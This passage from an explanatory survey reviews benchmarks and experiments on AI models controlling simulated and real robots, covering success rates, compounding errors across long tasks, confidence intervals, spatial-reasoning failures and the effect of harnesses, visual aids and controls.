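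In the first round, nine models attempted 16 workflows in eight workplaces, using two control interfaces. The launch announcement, in Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), describes both interfaces. In one, the model controls two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. In the other, it controls the Astribot S1, a mobile robot with two arms. Each model had one attempt at each workflow with each interface.

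With floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. No model completed any workflows with the robot body.

The robot's body adds a spatial problem that has little to do with seeing the cup. A floating gripper can approach the cup from any side, but an arm has a fixed length and limited joints, so the model has to park the robot within reach and choose an approach that keeps the elbow clear of the counter. Inverse kinematics can show whether the arm reaches a given point, but a person or program still has to decide where the robot should stand. The organisers attribute the zero scores to the combination of perception, planning and low-level control, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

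The samples are also small. By the method that NVIDIA uses, five successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 11% to 59%, and none in 16 with a rate of up to 21%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the drop from one success to none could easily be chance. The failure of all nine models in all 144 attempts is much stronger evidence. The organisers used a workflow only after a reference program with access to the simulator's internal data had completed it. This shows that each job is possible, though perhaps not with the Astribot's body.

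Fable 5.2 also used 38% of its requests for programming and file operations, including processing its camera pictures to see more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote no code on the long workflows and used 83% to 87% of their requests for movement commands. Writing code may have helped, but a comparison between four different models can't establish that. Fable 5.2 also used a lot of time and tokens, averaging about five hours and 54 million input tokens per workflow.

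The organisers compared their simulator with reality on three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote a control program for a two-armed robot and debugged it in simulation. The same program then ran on the real robot, using a depth camera to locate its targets. The program succeeded in 85.6% of the real attempts, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. The simulated physics is therefore fairly realistic for those tasks, although a finished program is easier to transfer to a real robot than a model making decisions for five hours.

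### How errors compound

The models did much better when the organisers tested steps separately. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 tasks, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, and Opus 5.5 completed 39. The launch announcement does not specify the control interface for these tasks, but it compares their results with the workflow totals for floating grippers, so they probably used floating grippers too.

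A simple formula explains why decent performance on single steps can turn into poor performance on whole jobs. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, then the whole job succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^n

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job 60% of the time and a twenty-step job 36% of the time. It would need a success rate of about 96.6% per step to have an even chance of finishing the twenty-step job.

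If the 80 tasks are the stages of the 16 workflows, each workflow has five stages on average. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 57.5% of the separate tasks. If success at each stage were independent, it would complete about 6% of five-stage workflows (0.575^5), or one of the 16, but it completed five. The same calculation predicts 0.4 of a workflow for Opus 5.5, which completed two. The assumption of independence made both predictions too low.

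One likely reason is that the easy steps tend to occur in the same workflows. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time in half the workflows and 20% of the time in the other half. The average per step is still 57.5%, but the model would complete about six of the 16 workflows, nearly all from the easier half. A model that works in a closed loop can also detect a mistake and repeat the step, which the formula doesn't account for.

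Other effects lower the result. The organisers set up a correct starting arrangement for each separate task, whereas each later stage of a full workflow starts from whatever the previous stage left behind. Loosely packed coffee grounds, for example, affect the brewing that follows. The accurate formula multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds given how the first ended, and so on. The organisers attribute the gap between success on single steps and on full workflows to small deviations that carry forward. Those deviations probably matter, but multiplying the separate success rates already predicts a larger gap than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 showed.

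Long tasks often also involve harder objects and movements, so it is hard to isolate the effect of length. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model tested before the robot training succeeded in only 1 of 540 RoboDojo runs, and the researchers attribute a large part of the failures on that benchmark to the length of its tasks. *LADDER* (2026) isolates length better by adding subgoals to a task while keeping the surroundings and the required skill the same.

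### Losing track of the body

*HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can keep track of where its robot is without having to manage grip or balance. The robot is a simulated human-shaped body in 41 furnished houses. Every half second, the model receives a colour picture from the body's viewpoint and a text record of recent steps, then chooses one of eight commands. Most commands specify an amount, such as a distance to walk, an angle to turn or a height to sit at. A separate network produces the movement. The body cannot fall over from a loss of balance, but walls block it and it can knock objects out of place. On average, it covered 97% of the commanded walking distance and 99% of the commanded turning angle, so most failures come from the model's choices.

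The model has to find an object, walk to within 20 cm of it and, if it is a couch, bed or toilet, sit on it. To succeed at each stage, the model must also recognise what it has achieved, by mentioning the object or choosing to stop. Li and colleagues tested nine models from July 2026 or earlier, in 1,218 runs each. The sitting rates below cover the 597 runs that included a seat.

| Model | Found the object | Reached it | Sat on it |
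|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

The other four models sat on the target in at most 0.2% of runs.

Models failed more often because they searched badly and never brought the target into view than because they did not recognize it. For the strongest models, recognition was a small part of the problem. The target appeared in Gemini 3.1's view in 69.9% of runs, and the model acknowledged it in 64.9%. Claude 4.8 was an exception, acknowledging the target in only 32.6% of runs although it appeared in 55.7%.

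In 68% of the runs in which a model found the object, it then failed to reach the object and stop there. Li and colleagues traced each failure to one main cause. In 30% of the failures, the model wrongly judged that it had arrived and stopped while still more than 20 cm away. In 20%, it reached the object but kept going, and in 14% it was stuck against an obstacle and kept commanding the robot to move forward. GPT-5.5 got within 20 cm of the object in 27.7% of its runs, but stopped there in only half of those runs.

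Sitting down was even harder. Of the 726 runs in which a model reached a seat, 513 failed at the last step. In 58% of these failures, the body sat down where there was no seat, and in another 14% it landed on the wrong object or the floor. Since the body has to turn its back to the seat before sitting, the model must keep track of something it can no longer see. This resembles the questions about a moved table, where models also had to work out the result of a change in position.

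Some part of the body, most often the legs or feet, was also in collision during 35% to 51% of steps, depending on the model. In one run, an arm knocked over a chair that had been clearly visible a few pictures earlier, and the model never registered the contact.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness", an ongoing estimate of where the body is and what its movements have caused. The interface is partly responsible, because it supplied no joint positions or touch signals, which a real robot can provide. The harness also had a large effect on the scores. It used a short, separate prompt to check each proposed movement. When the researchers removed this check in a trial of 100 runs with Gemma 4, the share of runs that reached the object fell from 27% to 2%.

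Later models seem to have some of the ability that earlier ones lacked. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, GPT-6 Astra used the grid of ceiling tiles in the camera picture to work out how far its fallen robot was tilted. Claude Opus 5.5 built its own simulation of a football-playing robot, found that the robot could not stay upright, and designed a kick that struck the ball during the fall. The perfect walking results in AA-Robotics-Sim also suggest progress, though those models had practice runs and could write code. But *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that five recent Claude models often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot.

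### Correcting mistakes after feedback

In RoTA-Bench, models had to correct the angle of a single object using new pictures. *SpatialAct* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested correction in whole scenes, also without a robot body. The researchers introduced errors, such as a cabinet that overlaps a wall or a chair that faces the wrong way, into simulated rooms and groups of buildings. Models received pictures of the scene from above and at an angle, and issued commands to move, rotate or resize objects. They then received new pictures, for up to 30 turns.

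Liu and colleagues calculated two scores. The repair rate, which gives partial credit, is

(errors before − errors after) / errors before

and the scene success rate is the share of scenes with no errors left. If a model fixes four errors out of five, its repair rate for that scene is 80%, but the scene doesn't count as a success. If it fixes one error and creates two, its repair rate is −20%.

| | Repair rate | Scene success rate |
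|---|---|---|
| People | 91.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.8% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | −1.2% | 3.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5V-Turbo have almost the same scene success rate, but GPT-5.4 removed about a fifth of the errors, while GLM-5V-Turbo ended with slightly more than it started with. Someone choosing between them would need both scores. The comparison with people is less direct because the seven human participants could drag objects with a mouse and change their viewpoint, while the models had two fixed views and typed numerical commands.

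Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better when it had to identify and fix an error in a single step, answering correctly 72.1% of the time. When it worked over several turns, only 29% of those turns reduced the number of errors, and in 57% of scenes it stopped while errors remained. In HumanCLAW, models also stopped too soon, wrongly announcing that they had arrived.

When Liu and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 a larger context window, it wrote more and took more turns, but its repair and success rates hardly changed. Results varied more with the kind of error. Models were best at correcting an object's orientation, which they can often do by turning that object alone, and worst at errors involving walls and roads. Moving a cabinet out of a wall may push it into a table, so the model has to plan where both will go before it moves either one.

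## Trials on real robots

Trials on real robots include difficulties that simulators mostly leave out, but they are slow because somebody has to put the objects back after each one. *Understanding Robots* reports that Pantograph, a robotics startup, needed six robots and a day and a half to run 160 trials of two models. Researchers often stop after five to twenty runs of each task, which is enough to detect a large change, such as the one between October 2025 and September 2026, but not a small one.

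### A wheeled robot, a robot dog and a drone

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could deliver butter indoors by controlling a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a stereo camera and a laser scanner. The robot has no arms, so the models did not have to grasp anything, and navigation software drew the map and steered around obstacles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while three people who drove the robot with the same tools averaged 95%.

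All six models are now old. A little under half of that gap came from two tasks that test social sense more than geometry. In one, the robot had to notice that the customer had left the spot marked on the map, and in the other it had to wait until the customer confirmed taking the butter.

The models made basic spatial errors. One task limited each drive to 4 m, so the model had to break a long route into steps. Models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, ignoring walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five runs, which Sharrock and colleagues attributed to luck, because its failed drives had let the robot drift around a corner. In another task, Opus 4.1 could see three packages and turned 45 degrees to the right for a better view of one. Turning 45 degrees back would have restored the original view, but the model turned 90 degrees to the left, then another 90,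 wrote that it was lost and gave up. On another occasion, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot drove off the edge.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a model helps people program a robot. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked them to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

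Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone (*Project Fetch*, 2026). On the four tasks that both teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. It was about 20 times as fast as the team with Claude and wrote about a tenth as much code.

This result is about programming. The tasks included connecting to the camera and the laser scanner and writing a program to detect the ball, and the people had lost time choosing between ways to reach the sensors. Opus 4.7 did much worse at moving the ball. It could place the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but its control was poor and the ball didn't reach the start. People steering by hand managed it with some practice. They worked in a closed loop, watching the ball drift, relating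 the drift to their last command and adjusting the next one. The volunteers who tried to write a program for this step also failed, and only a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded.

In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, a spatial error is easier to isolate. The job was to fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs, which also made Butter-Bench, split the job into five parts:

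- building a 3D model of the office from video and slicing it into a map of obstacles
- locating the drone on that map
- flying between rooms
- detecting the person
- following the person

Andon Labs ran 15 models through simulated versions of each part and compared their results with those of algorithms its staff had developed with coding agents. By mid-2026, the best results had reached nearly 100% of that baseline on four parts but only about 47% on building the 3D model.

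Claude Fable 5, the best of the 15, then flew the real drone. It followed the person more closely than the reference algorithm but could not get from one room to another. Errors in its 3D model led to errors in locating the drone and planning its path, and it flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Without the separate tests, the crash could have looked like a steering error.

Fable 5 could do some careful geometry. In one simulated run, it estimated the tilt of the drone's camera from the grout lines between floor tiles. Parallel lines on a floor appear to converge on a vanishing point, and the pinhole relation converts that point's height in the image into an angle. The estimate was within four degrees of the true tilt. That is good for a rough estimate, but a four-degree error amounts to about 35 cm at a distance of 5 m, which is too much for precise work.

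The drone tests also showed that a model's best run, which is what a demonstration video usually shows, can overstate its typical performance. When Andon Labs ran ten simulations of each part, Fable 5 reached the baseline at least once on four parts, but its average run reached it on only three. The best runs were about six months ahead of the average ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and the block in the bowl

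Robocurve tests general-purpose models on physical robot arms. Its Y Combinator profile presents independent benchmarks as an alternative to developers' demo videos. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes Robocurve's equipment, a pair of YAM arms with six degrees of freedom each. The harness gives the model camera images and the arms' readings of their position, which the models in HumanCLAW did not have. The model commands the arms and grippers directly.

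GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, placed a block in a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Fable 5, released that June. Jay Chooi, one of Robocurve's founders, described the change to Understanding Robots as a "huge jump". That July, Anthropic had reported success rates of 0 to 5.5% for general models moving a simulated gripper directly.

The same model succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts when Robocurve asked it to press a puzzle piece into a tight slot.

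Putting the block in the bowl takes much less precision than fitting the puzzle piece into its slot. Suppose the block is 4 cm wide and the bowl is 16 cm across. The gripper can then be up to 6 cm off in any direction, and the angle of the block hardly matters. If the puzzle piece is 5 cm long and the slot is 1 mm larger, there is half a millimetre to spare on each side, and the piece jams if it is more than about one degree out of line. In the earlier example of a camera half a metre from the bench, half a millimetre is less than one pixel. A model could therefore locate objects well enough to put the block in the bowl nearly every time and still miss the slot.

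Pressing also involves contact, but there is some evidence that the lack of a sense of touch isn't what makes it hard. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected inserting a key to require force sensing, then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots do it from camera images alone. The robots' policies had learned from demonstrations, typically hundreds per task, in which a person operated the robot. So camera images can provide enough information for some tight insertions. Astra may lack practice at turning small differences in the image into small corrections of the hand, though Robocurve's success rate alone isn't enough to confirm this.

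Results from other trials on real robots were closer to those for the puzzle piece than to those for the block. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested Astra five times on each of five tasks, without training it for them. Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts, and its errors included wrong rotations and trouble with tight geometry. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six tasks with Robocurve's arms. They concluded that the models can perform a variety of tasks but are not yet precise or efficient enough to finish them within a practical number of actions.

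The lowest figure comes from *RoboDojo*, a benchmark on which Astra had briefly led the simulated ranking and which also has 18 tasks for real robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) covers 33 trials of Astra on 12 of these tasks. Only one trial, in stacking bowls, was a full success. In many of the trials that scored zero, the robot approached, grasped or carried the object but never met the final condition. The team did not complete the official test because of a safety stop, and some tasks had only one trial, so one success in 33 is a poor estimate of Astra's score on the full set. The result does show that a high rank in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance on a real arm.

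*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Astra wrote code to make a real robot hand grasp a toy. The hand never lifted it. When people wrote the scripts, the same hand lifted the toy every time, so the problem was Astra's code, not the hardware.

### What twenty trials can show

Nineteen successes in 20 attempts do not mean that the true success rate is 95%. A model with a true rate of 85% would sometimes do as well by luck. The Clopper–Pearson method behind NVIDIA's intervals works as follows. For a 95% confidence interval, the lower end is the rate p at which 19 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

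20p^19(1 − p) + p^20 = 0.025, so p = 0.751

The upper end is the rate at which 19 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p^20 = 0.025, so p = 0.999

The interval for Astra's success rate at putting the block in the bowl is 75.1% to 99.9%. For the puzzle piece, with 2 successes in 20, the same method gives 1.2% to 31.7%. If Fable 5's 5% was one success in 20, its interval is 0.1% to 24.9%.

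The intervals for Fable 5 and Astra on the block are 50 points apart, so chance can't plausibly explain the jump. It also can't explain the difference between the block and the puzzle piece. On Butter-Bench, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 12 successes in 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 11, a gap too small to show which model is better.

By contrast, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested Astra in 800 simulated episodes of tasks that require remembering something seen earlier. Astra succeeded in 737, or 92.1%, with an interval of 90.1% to 93.8%. This rate is slightly lower than 19 out of 20, but the larger sample makes it much better evidence of reliability.

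The lower end of the interval matters most to a laboratory. If a robot has to move 96 tubes and its true success rate is 99.9%, it will probably drop none of them. At 75.1%, it will drop about 24. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish these two rates. Raising the lower end to 99% would take about 367 successes in a row. The calculation also holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects the next, so it doesn't cover a new kind of tube, a moved lamp or a camera that somebody has knocked.

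### Reliability and speed

A success rate also leaves out how long the robot takes. PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) measures both on a real robot arm and compares models with people who operate the same robot remotely. The table's last column converts successes per minute into the average time per success.

| Controller | Success rate | Successes per minute | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person operating the robot | 94.7% | 1.83 | 33 seconds |
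| Best robot policy | 71.2% | 3.08 | 19 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 0.45 | 133 seconds |

Astra's success rate is seven points below that of the best robot policy, even though Astra was not built to control this arm. The policy is nearly seven times as fast as Astra, and faster than a person using the same robot.

The best choice among the three depends on how much harm a failure does. If each failed attempt counts once, the robot policy has about 185 successes and 75 failures in an hour, Astra has 27 successes and 15 failures, and the person has 110 successes and 6 failures. In a warehouse, somebody can pick up a dropped item and try again. If the item is a patient's only blood sample, 75 failures an hour are far worse than a slow robot, and Astra's 15 would also be unacceptable.

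In *How do you know if you're making progress?*, PhAIL's developers scored the same runs by success rate, by speed relative to people and by how often a model would beat a person in a race. Each measure ranked a different model first.

The leaderboard's results from different dates should also be compared with care. *Introducing phail* gives the first results, from March 2026, in which the best policy, π0.5, completed 48.5% of its items, moved 64 an hour and needed an operator's help every four minutes. The completion rate had risen to 71.2% half a year later, but the tasks or the way of counting must have changed too, because people operating the robot moved 330 items an hour in March and had only about 110 successes an hour in the later figures.

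Astra is slow because it takes time to reason about new pictures, call tools and try again after mistakes. In the real trials reported in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, repeated attempts and corrections could stretch a run to about 20 minutes. A rack of tubes stays still while the model works, but liquid keeps moving once a pour starts, so a model that controls the arm directly has to plan the whole pour in advance or hand it to faster software.

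### Why the ranking depends on the tasks

Scores by category show how much Astra's brief lead on RoboDojo depended on the choice of tasks. The simulated tasks in *RoboDojo* (2026) involve 24 skills, from stacking to hammering, and the organisers sort them into five categories: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* compares Astra with DM0.5, a specialised robot model.

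| | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28.97 | 24.90 |
| Precision | 12.65 | 24.82 |
| Open tasks | 34.36 | 2.43 |

If the average gives all five categories equal weight, the remaining three average about 32.6 for Astra and 32.4 for DM0.5. These scores are nearly tied, so the order depends on open tasks and precision. Astra scores higher overall because its lead on open tasks is larger than its deficit on precision. Without the open tasks, DM0.5 would lead by 30.5 to 27.6.

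Both rankings are reasonable because they suit different uses. The open tasks reward general knowledge, which a household robot would need constantly. The precision score is more relevant to a laboratory that wants tubes placed in a rack, and there DM0.5 scores twice as much as Astra but still does poorly. RoboDojo's organisers now rank robot policies separately from systems like Astra on the simulated leaderboard.

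Astra does better on other sets of tasks. On the memory tasks, it beat the best trained policy on the leaderboard by 31 points. On RoboLab, NVIDIA's set of 120 simulated tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a success rate of 57.1% for Astra and 28.0% for π0.5, the best VLA in the comparison. RoboLab tests visual recognition, understanding of relations and reasoning about procedures, which a general model ought to be good at.

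Leaderboards also have more ordinary problems. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot policies. Some teams that signed up to assess policies often didn't finish their evaluations. The site now marks models with few trials, one of which was competing for first place. Many of the strongest American robotics companies don't appear on such rankings, so the top-ranked policy may not be the best one available. Understanding Robots points out that the public knows the latest models from Generalist, Skild and Dyna mostly through the companies' own videos and blog posts.

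### Whether general models will replace robot policies

Some researchers expect models like Astra to make separate robot policies unnecessary. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could well handle the reasoning and the movements. Isola sees an advantage in distribution, because a general model runs in a data centre and could operate any connected robot as a tool, with no new sensors or chips on board. Engineers now adapt most robot software to one type of machine at a time. Leet and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods backed by more computing power tend to overtake systems built on specialist knowledge. They say this could happen in robotics but don't predict that it will.

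The memory tasks offer some evidence that general models are good at more than planning. When Astra chose the gripper's positions itself, it succeeded in 92.1% of episodes. Another team reported 79.1% for a system that used Astra only as a planner above other software. But the two systems differ in other ways, and these were simulated tasks in which remembering was a large part of the difficulty.

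Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over. It reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

In the Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra needed 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each to control 30 seconds of simulated walking. The calls took 2.8 hours in total, and the researchers had to pause the simulated physics during them. In another experiment, Astra worked with the policy π0.5, correcting its target and preparing the contact before π0.5 took over. The combination succeeded on 48% of a subset of RoboDojo and used about 45% fewer tokens than direct control.

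Robot policies are also becoming more general, which weakens the case for replacing them. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild both showed models that could carry out a task after a single human demonstration. When asked to put a block in a bowl covered by a sheet of paper, Generalist's GEN-1.5 removed the paper without being told to. The next day, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could do the same by direct control, but it took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for a specialised model.

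For the next few years, the combination seems safer because each part does the work it already does well. The objection about speed matters less on a laboratory bench, but the lack of precision is harder to overcome. DM0.5's score of about 25 on RoboDojo's precision tasks suggests that handing the movements to a robot policy will help but won't be enough to get the tubes into the rack reliably.

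## Experiments that give models depth, position or better controls

GPT-6 Astra failed 18 of 20 attempts with the puzzle piece, possibly because it misjudged where the slot was or because it steered badly. Researchers can separate these causes by supplying one missing thing while keeping the model, robot and task the same. EmbodiedLab, a simulated laboratory, does this by supplying true depth and ready-made skills.

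The size of the change also indicates how often the model located the object without help. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the model locates the object, with probability a, and then handles it correctly, with probability b. If the two are independent, the success rate is a × b. Supplying the exact location sets a to 1, so the success rate becomes b, and the original a is the old rate divided by the new one. For example, if success rises from 20% to 40%, the model was locating the object half the time, and 60% of attempts still fail for some other reason.

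If success doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The model may already have been able to locate the object, or it may have been unable to read the location in the form the researchers chose. Another fault can also hide the benefit. For example, a model that handles objects correctly 2% of the time can't succeed more often than that, however well it locates them.

### The same models with different controls

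The broadest set of such experiments is in *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), for which Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five providers. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest average across robots and interfaces, at 0.389, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest, at 0.115.

The comparisons between conditions are now more useful than the absolute scores. The researchers paused the simulator between calls in the tests of motor forces and written controllers, but not in those of the robot arm. The scores from the paused tests are therefore a best case, for a model faster than any that existed. All twelve models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* links that model's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had advertised with 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission.

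The simplest tasks were balancing a pendulum, making a one-legged robot hop, and keeping a ball in the air with two pinball flippers. These tasks need little or no vision, so they mostly test whether a model can predict how things move. Newer Claude models generally did better, but on the pendulum and the flippers their first attempts were not much better than those of older models. The exception was Mythos Preview, which made many good first attempts at the pendulum. The newer models gained more from seeing how earlier attempts had failed.

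Legged robots were harder. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could write a program that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The four-legged robot sometimes started on its back, and Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet from that position.

For the arm, the researchers used 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, and ran each task five times per model. After every movement, the model received pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never an object's coordinates. Success rates under direct control ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview the highest. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks because it made more mistakes and adjustments along the way.

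Next, the researchers kept the same tasks but gave the models a robot policy, MolmoAct, to supervise. Every model's success rate rose substantially. MolmoAct is very good at these tasks on its own, and *DepthVLA* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averages 86.6% on LIBERO. Every model that supervised it did worse than MolmoAct alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap.

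A supervisor can lower the success rate on familiar tasks only by replacing good movements with worse ones. Mythos Preview was the strongest model under direct control, but as a supervisor it finished behind Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It overrode the policy more often than they did in cases where the proposed movement would have worked.

The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted its proposed movements about as often as before, which suggests that they weren't judging them. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer, but could seldom find better ones. Only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the new tasks. Each model had just 36 attempts, so the ranking is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because recognising a bad movement takes less spatial skill than finding a good one. A model that can find good movements will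 also sometimes interfere when it shouldn't.

### A distance the model can ask for

Berman and colleagues also gave the models extra information about the scene. For the arm, this was a depth map, labelled outlines around the objects, or a cursor. The cursor was a red X on the gripper camera's image. The model could move it to any point and query which object was there and how far away it was.

The other tests used a simulated four-legged robot with a walking policy. They covered eleven navigation tasks, such as finding a hidden sphere, getting through a maze, and returning to the start from memory.

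| Information added | Robot | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map | Arm | Roughly none |
| Labelled outlines | Arm | Roughly none |
| Cursor | Arm | A large gain for every model |
| Depth colours over the camera picture | Four-legged | Roughly none, or a small loss for stronger models |
| Crosshair | Four-legged | Roughly none |
| Camera behind and above the robot | Four-legged | From a loss of 3.6 points for Opus 4.6 to a gain of 10.7 for Mythos Preview |
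| Compass heading in degrees | Four-legged | A gain for every model |

On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). The 95% confidence intervals, 1.3% to 16.5% and 19.5% to 46.7%, do not overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the cursor removed every error of location, the formula above implies that Mythos Preview located things well enough in about 19% of attempts (6/32) without it. In that case, location could not have been the only problem, because 68% of attempts still failed with the cursor. The cursor probably did not remove all of these errors, because the model still had to point it at the right place and turn the answer into a movement.

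The depth map also provided distances but barely helped. The cursor returns the distance to a single point, whereas a depth map spreads distances over the whole picture, and the model has to find the relevant one. Berman and colleagues suggest that this signal is too diffuse. The cursor also identifies the object. Labelled outlines did that too but didn't help, so a model may need both the distance and the object's identity at the same point before it can act on either. Whatever the reason, adding a depth camera to a laboratory robot may achieve little if its output reaches the model only as another picture.

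The compass supplies even less information, a single number, but it helped every model. A small error in heading becomes a large error in position as a robot walks. In one task the robot had to walk about 25 feet (7.6 m) to a table. A heading 10 degrees off would put it 7.6 × sin 10° = 1.3 m to one side. The models could already see the room, but they had trouble keeping track of which way they faced. HumanCLAW's models had similar trouble tracking the position of their own bodies.

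The view from behind helped on tasks that required the model to track its position over time, but usually hurt on tasks that depended on seeing ahead. Only the newer models gained from it overall, so how much an aid helps depends partly on the model using it.

In another test, the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions produced by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they must have been getting less from the pictures than Gemini could put into words. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse without pictures, and Gemini's performance dropped more than theirs. The newer models were evidently using details that the descriptions left out. This is direct evidence that models had become better at extracting spatial information, independently of any change in their controls.

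### More thinking and less memory

Larger reasoning budgets mostly didn't help, though they ought to have if the models had the right information and simply needed time to work through it. On the navigation tasks, Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 whether it had no reasoning, a fixed budget or the maximum. Mythos Preview's score rose from 40.2 at a low setting to 54.1 at the maximum, a gain as large as those from the visual aids. GPT-5.4 also improved with more reasoning when it controlled legged robots. Berman and colleagues think that for most of the other models, longer deliberation may interfere with quick reactions.

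The memory tests removed information instead of adding it. In the arm tasks, the researchers deleted most of the history, keeping the first ten turns and either the last twelve or the last six. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved, so the deleted turns were apparently of little use to the other models. But a kitchen task with a fixed arm doesn't require much memory, because the current picture shows nearly everything the model needs. The result is weaker evidence about a robot that has left the room it started in.

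In one navigation task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to plan all its movement commands in advance, with no camera or other feedback. Models generally struggled at first and improved with practice runs, though Mythos Preview did well after seeing a single example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The models seem to have learned the short sequence of commands by correcting it, without acquiring a general ability to turn a map into a route.

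### The robot dog in the office

Berman and colleagues also tested models on a real robot dog, a Unitree Go2, but with too few runs to calculate reliable success rates. In the real version of the blue X task, the robot started with its back to the table. Models usually turned the robot until the table came into view, then moved it towards the table. Many stopped more than a metre short. Older models steered off course, and their output described the robot as getting closer to the table while it was moving away. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table, and the researchers had to stop the robot as it headed for the door.

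They then asked models to take the dog once around the office hallway using vision alone. Every model failed, whatever harness or aid the researchers tried. Some models passed the opening to a corridor without detecting it. Others treated the turn into the corridor as complete when it wasn't, so they turned again or went the wrong way. A model that overshot a turn often became disoriented and went back the way it had come.

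The walking policy handled balance and leg movements, so these failures have little to do with grip or motor control. They are among the clearest spatial failures in the experiments, and they also show the limits of visual aids. With depth colours added to the dog's camera picture, Opus 4.6 often described the colours correctly, but at a corner with plants and a water cooler it ignored the colours and turned towards the obstacles.

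### The same Astra in two harnesses

A harness can limit a model's performance even when it supplies all the necessary information. In November 2026, Robocurve compared two harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 66% in one and 97% in the other. Robocurve then added the better harness's tools to the weaker one and allowed several moves per turn, which closed the gap on the task it tested.

The task was to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Laurente-Ticong reports results for the original and modified controls, with the same limit on model calls for each.

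| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

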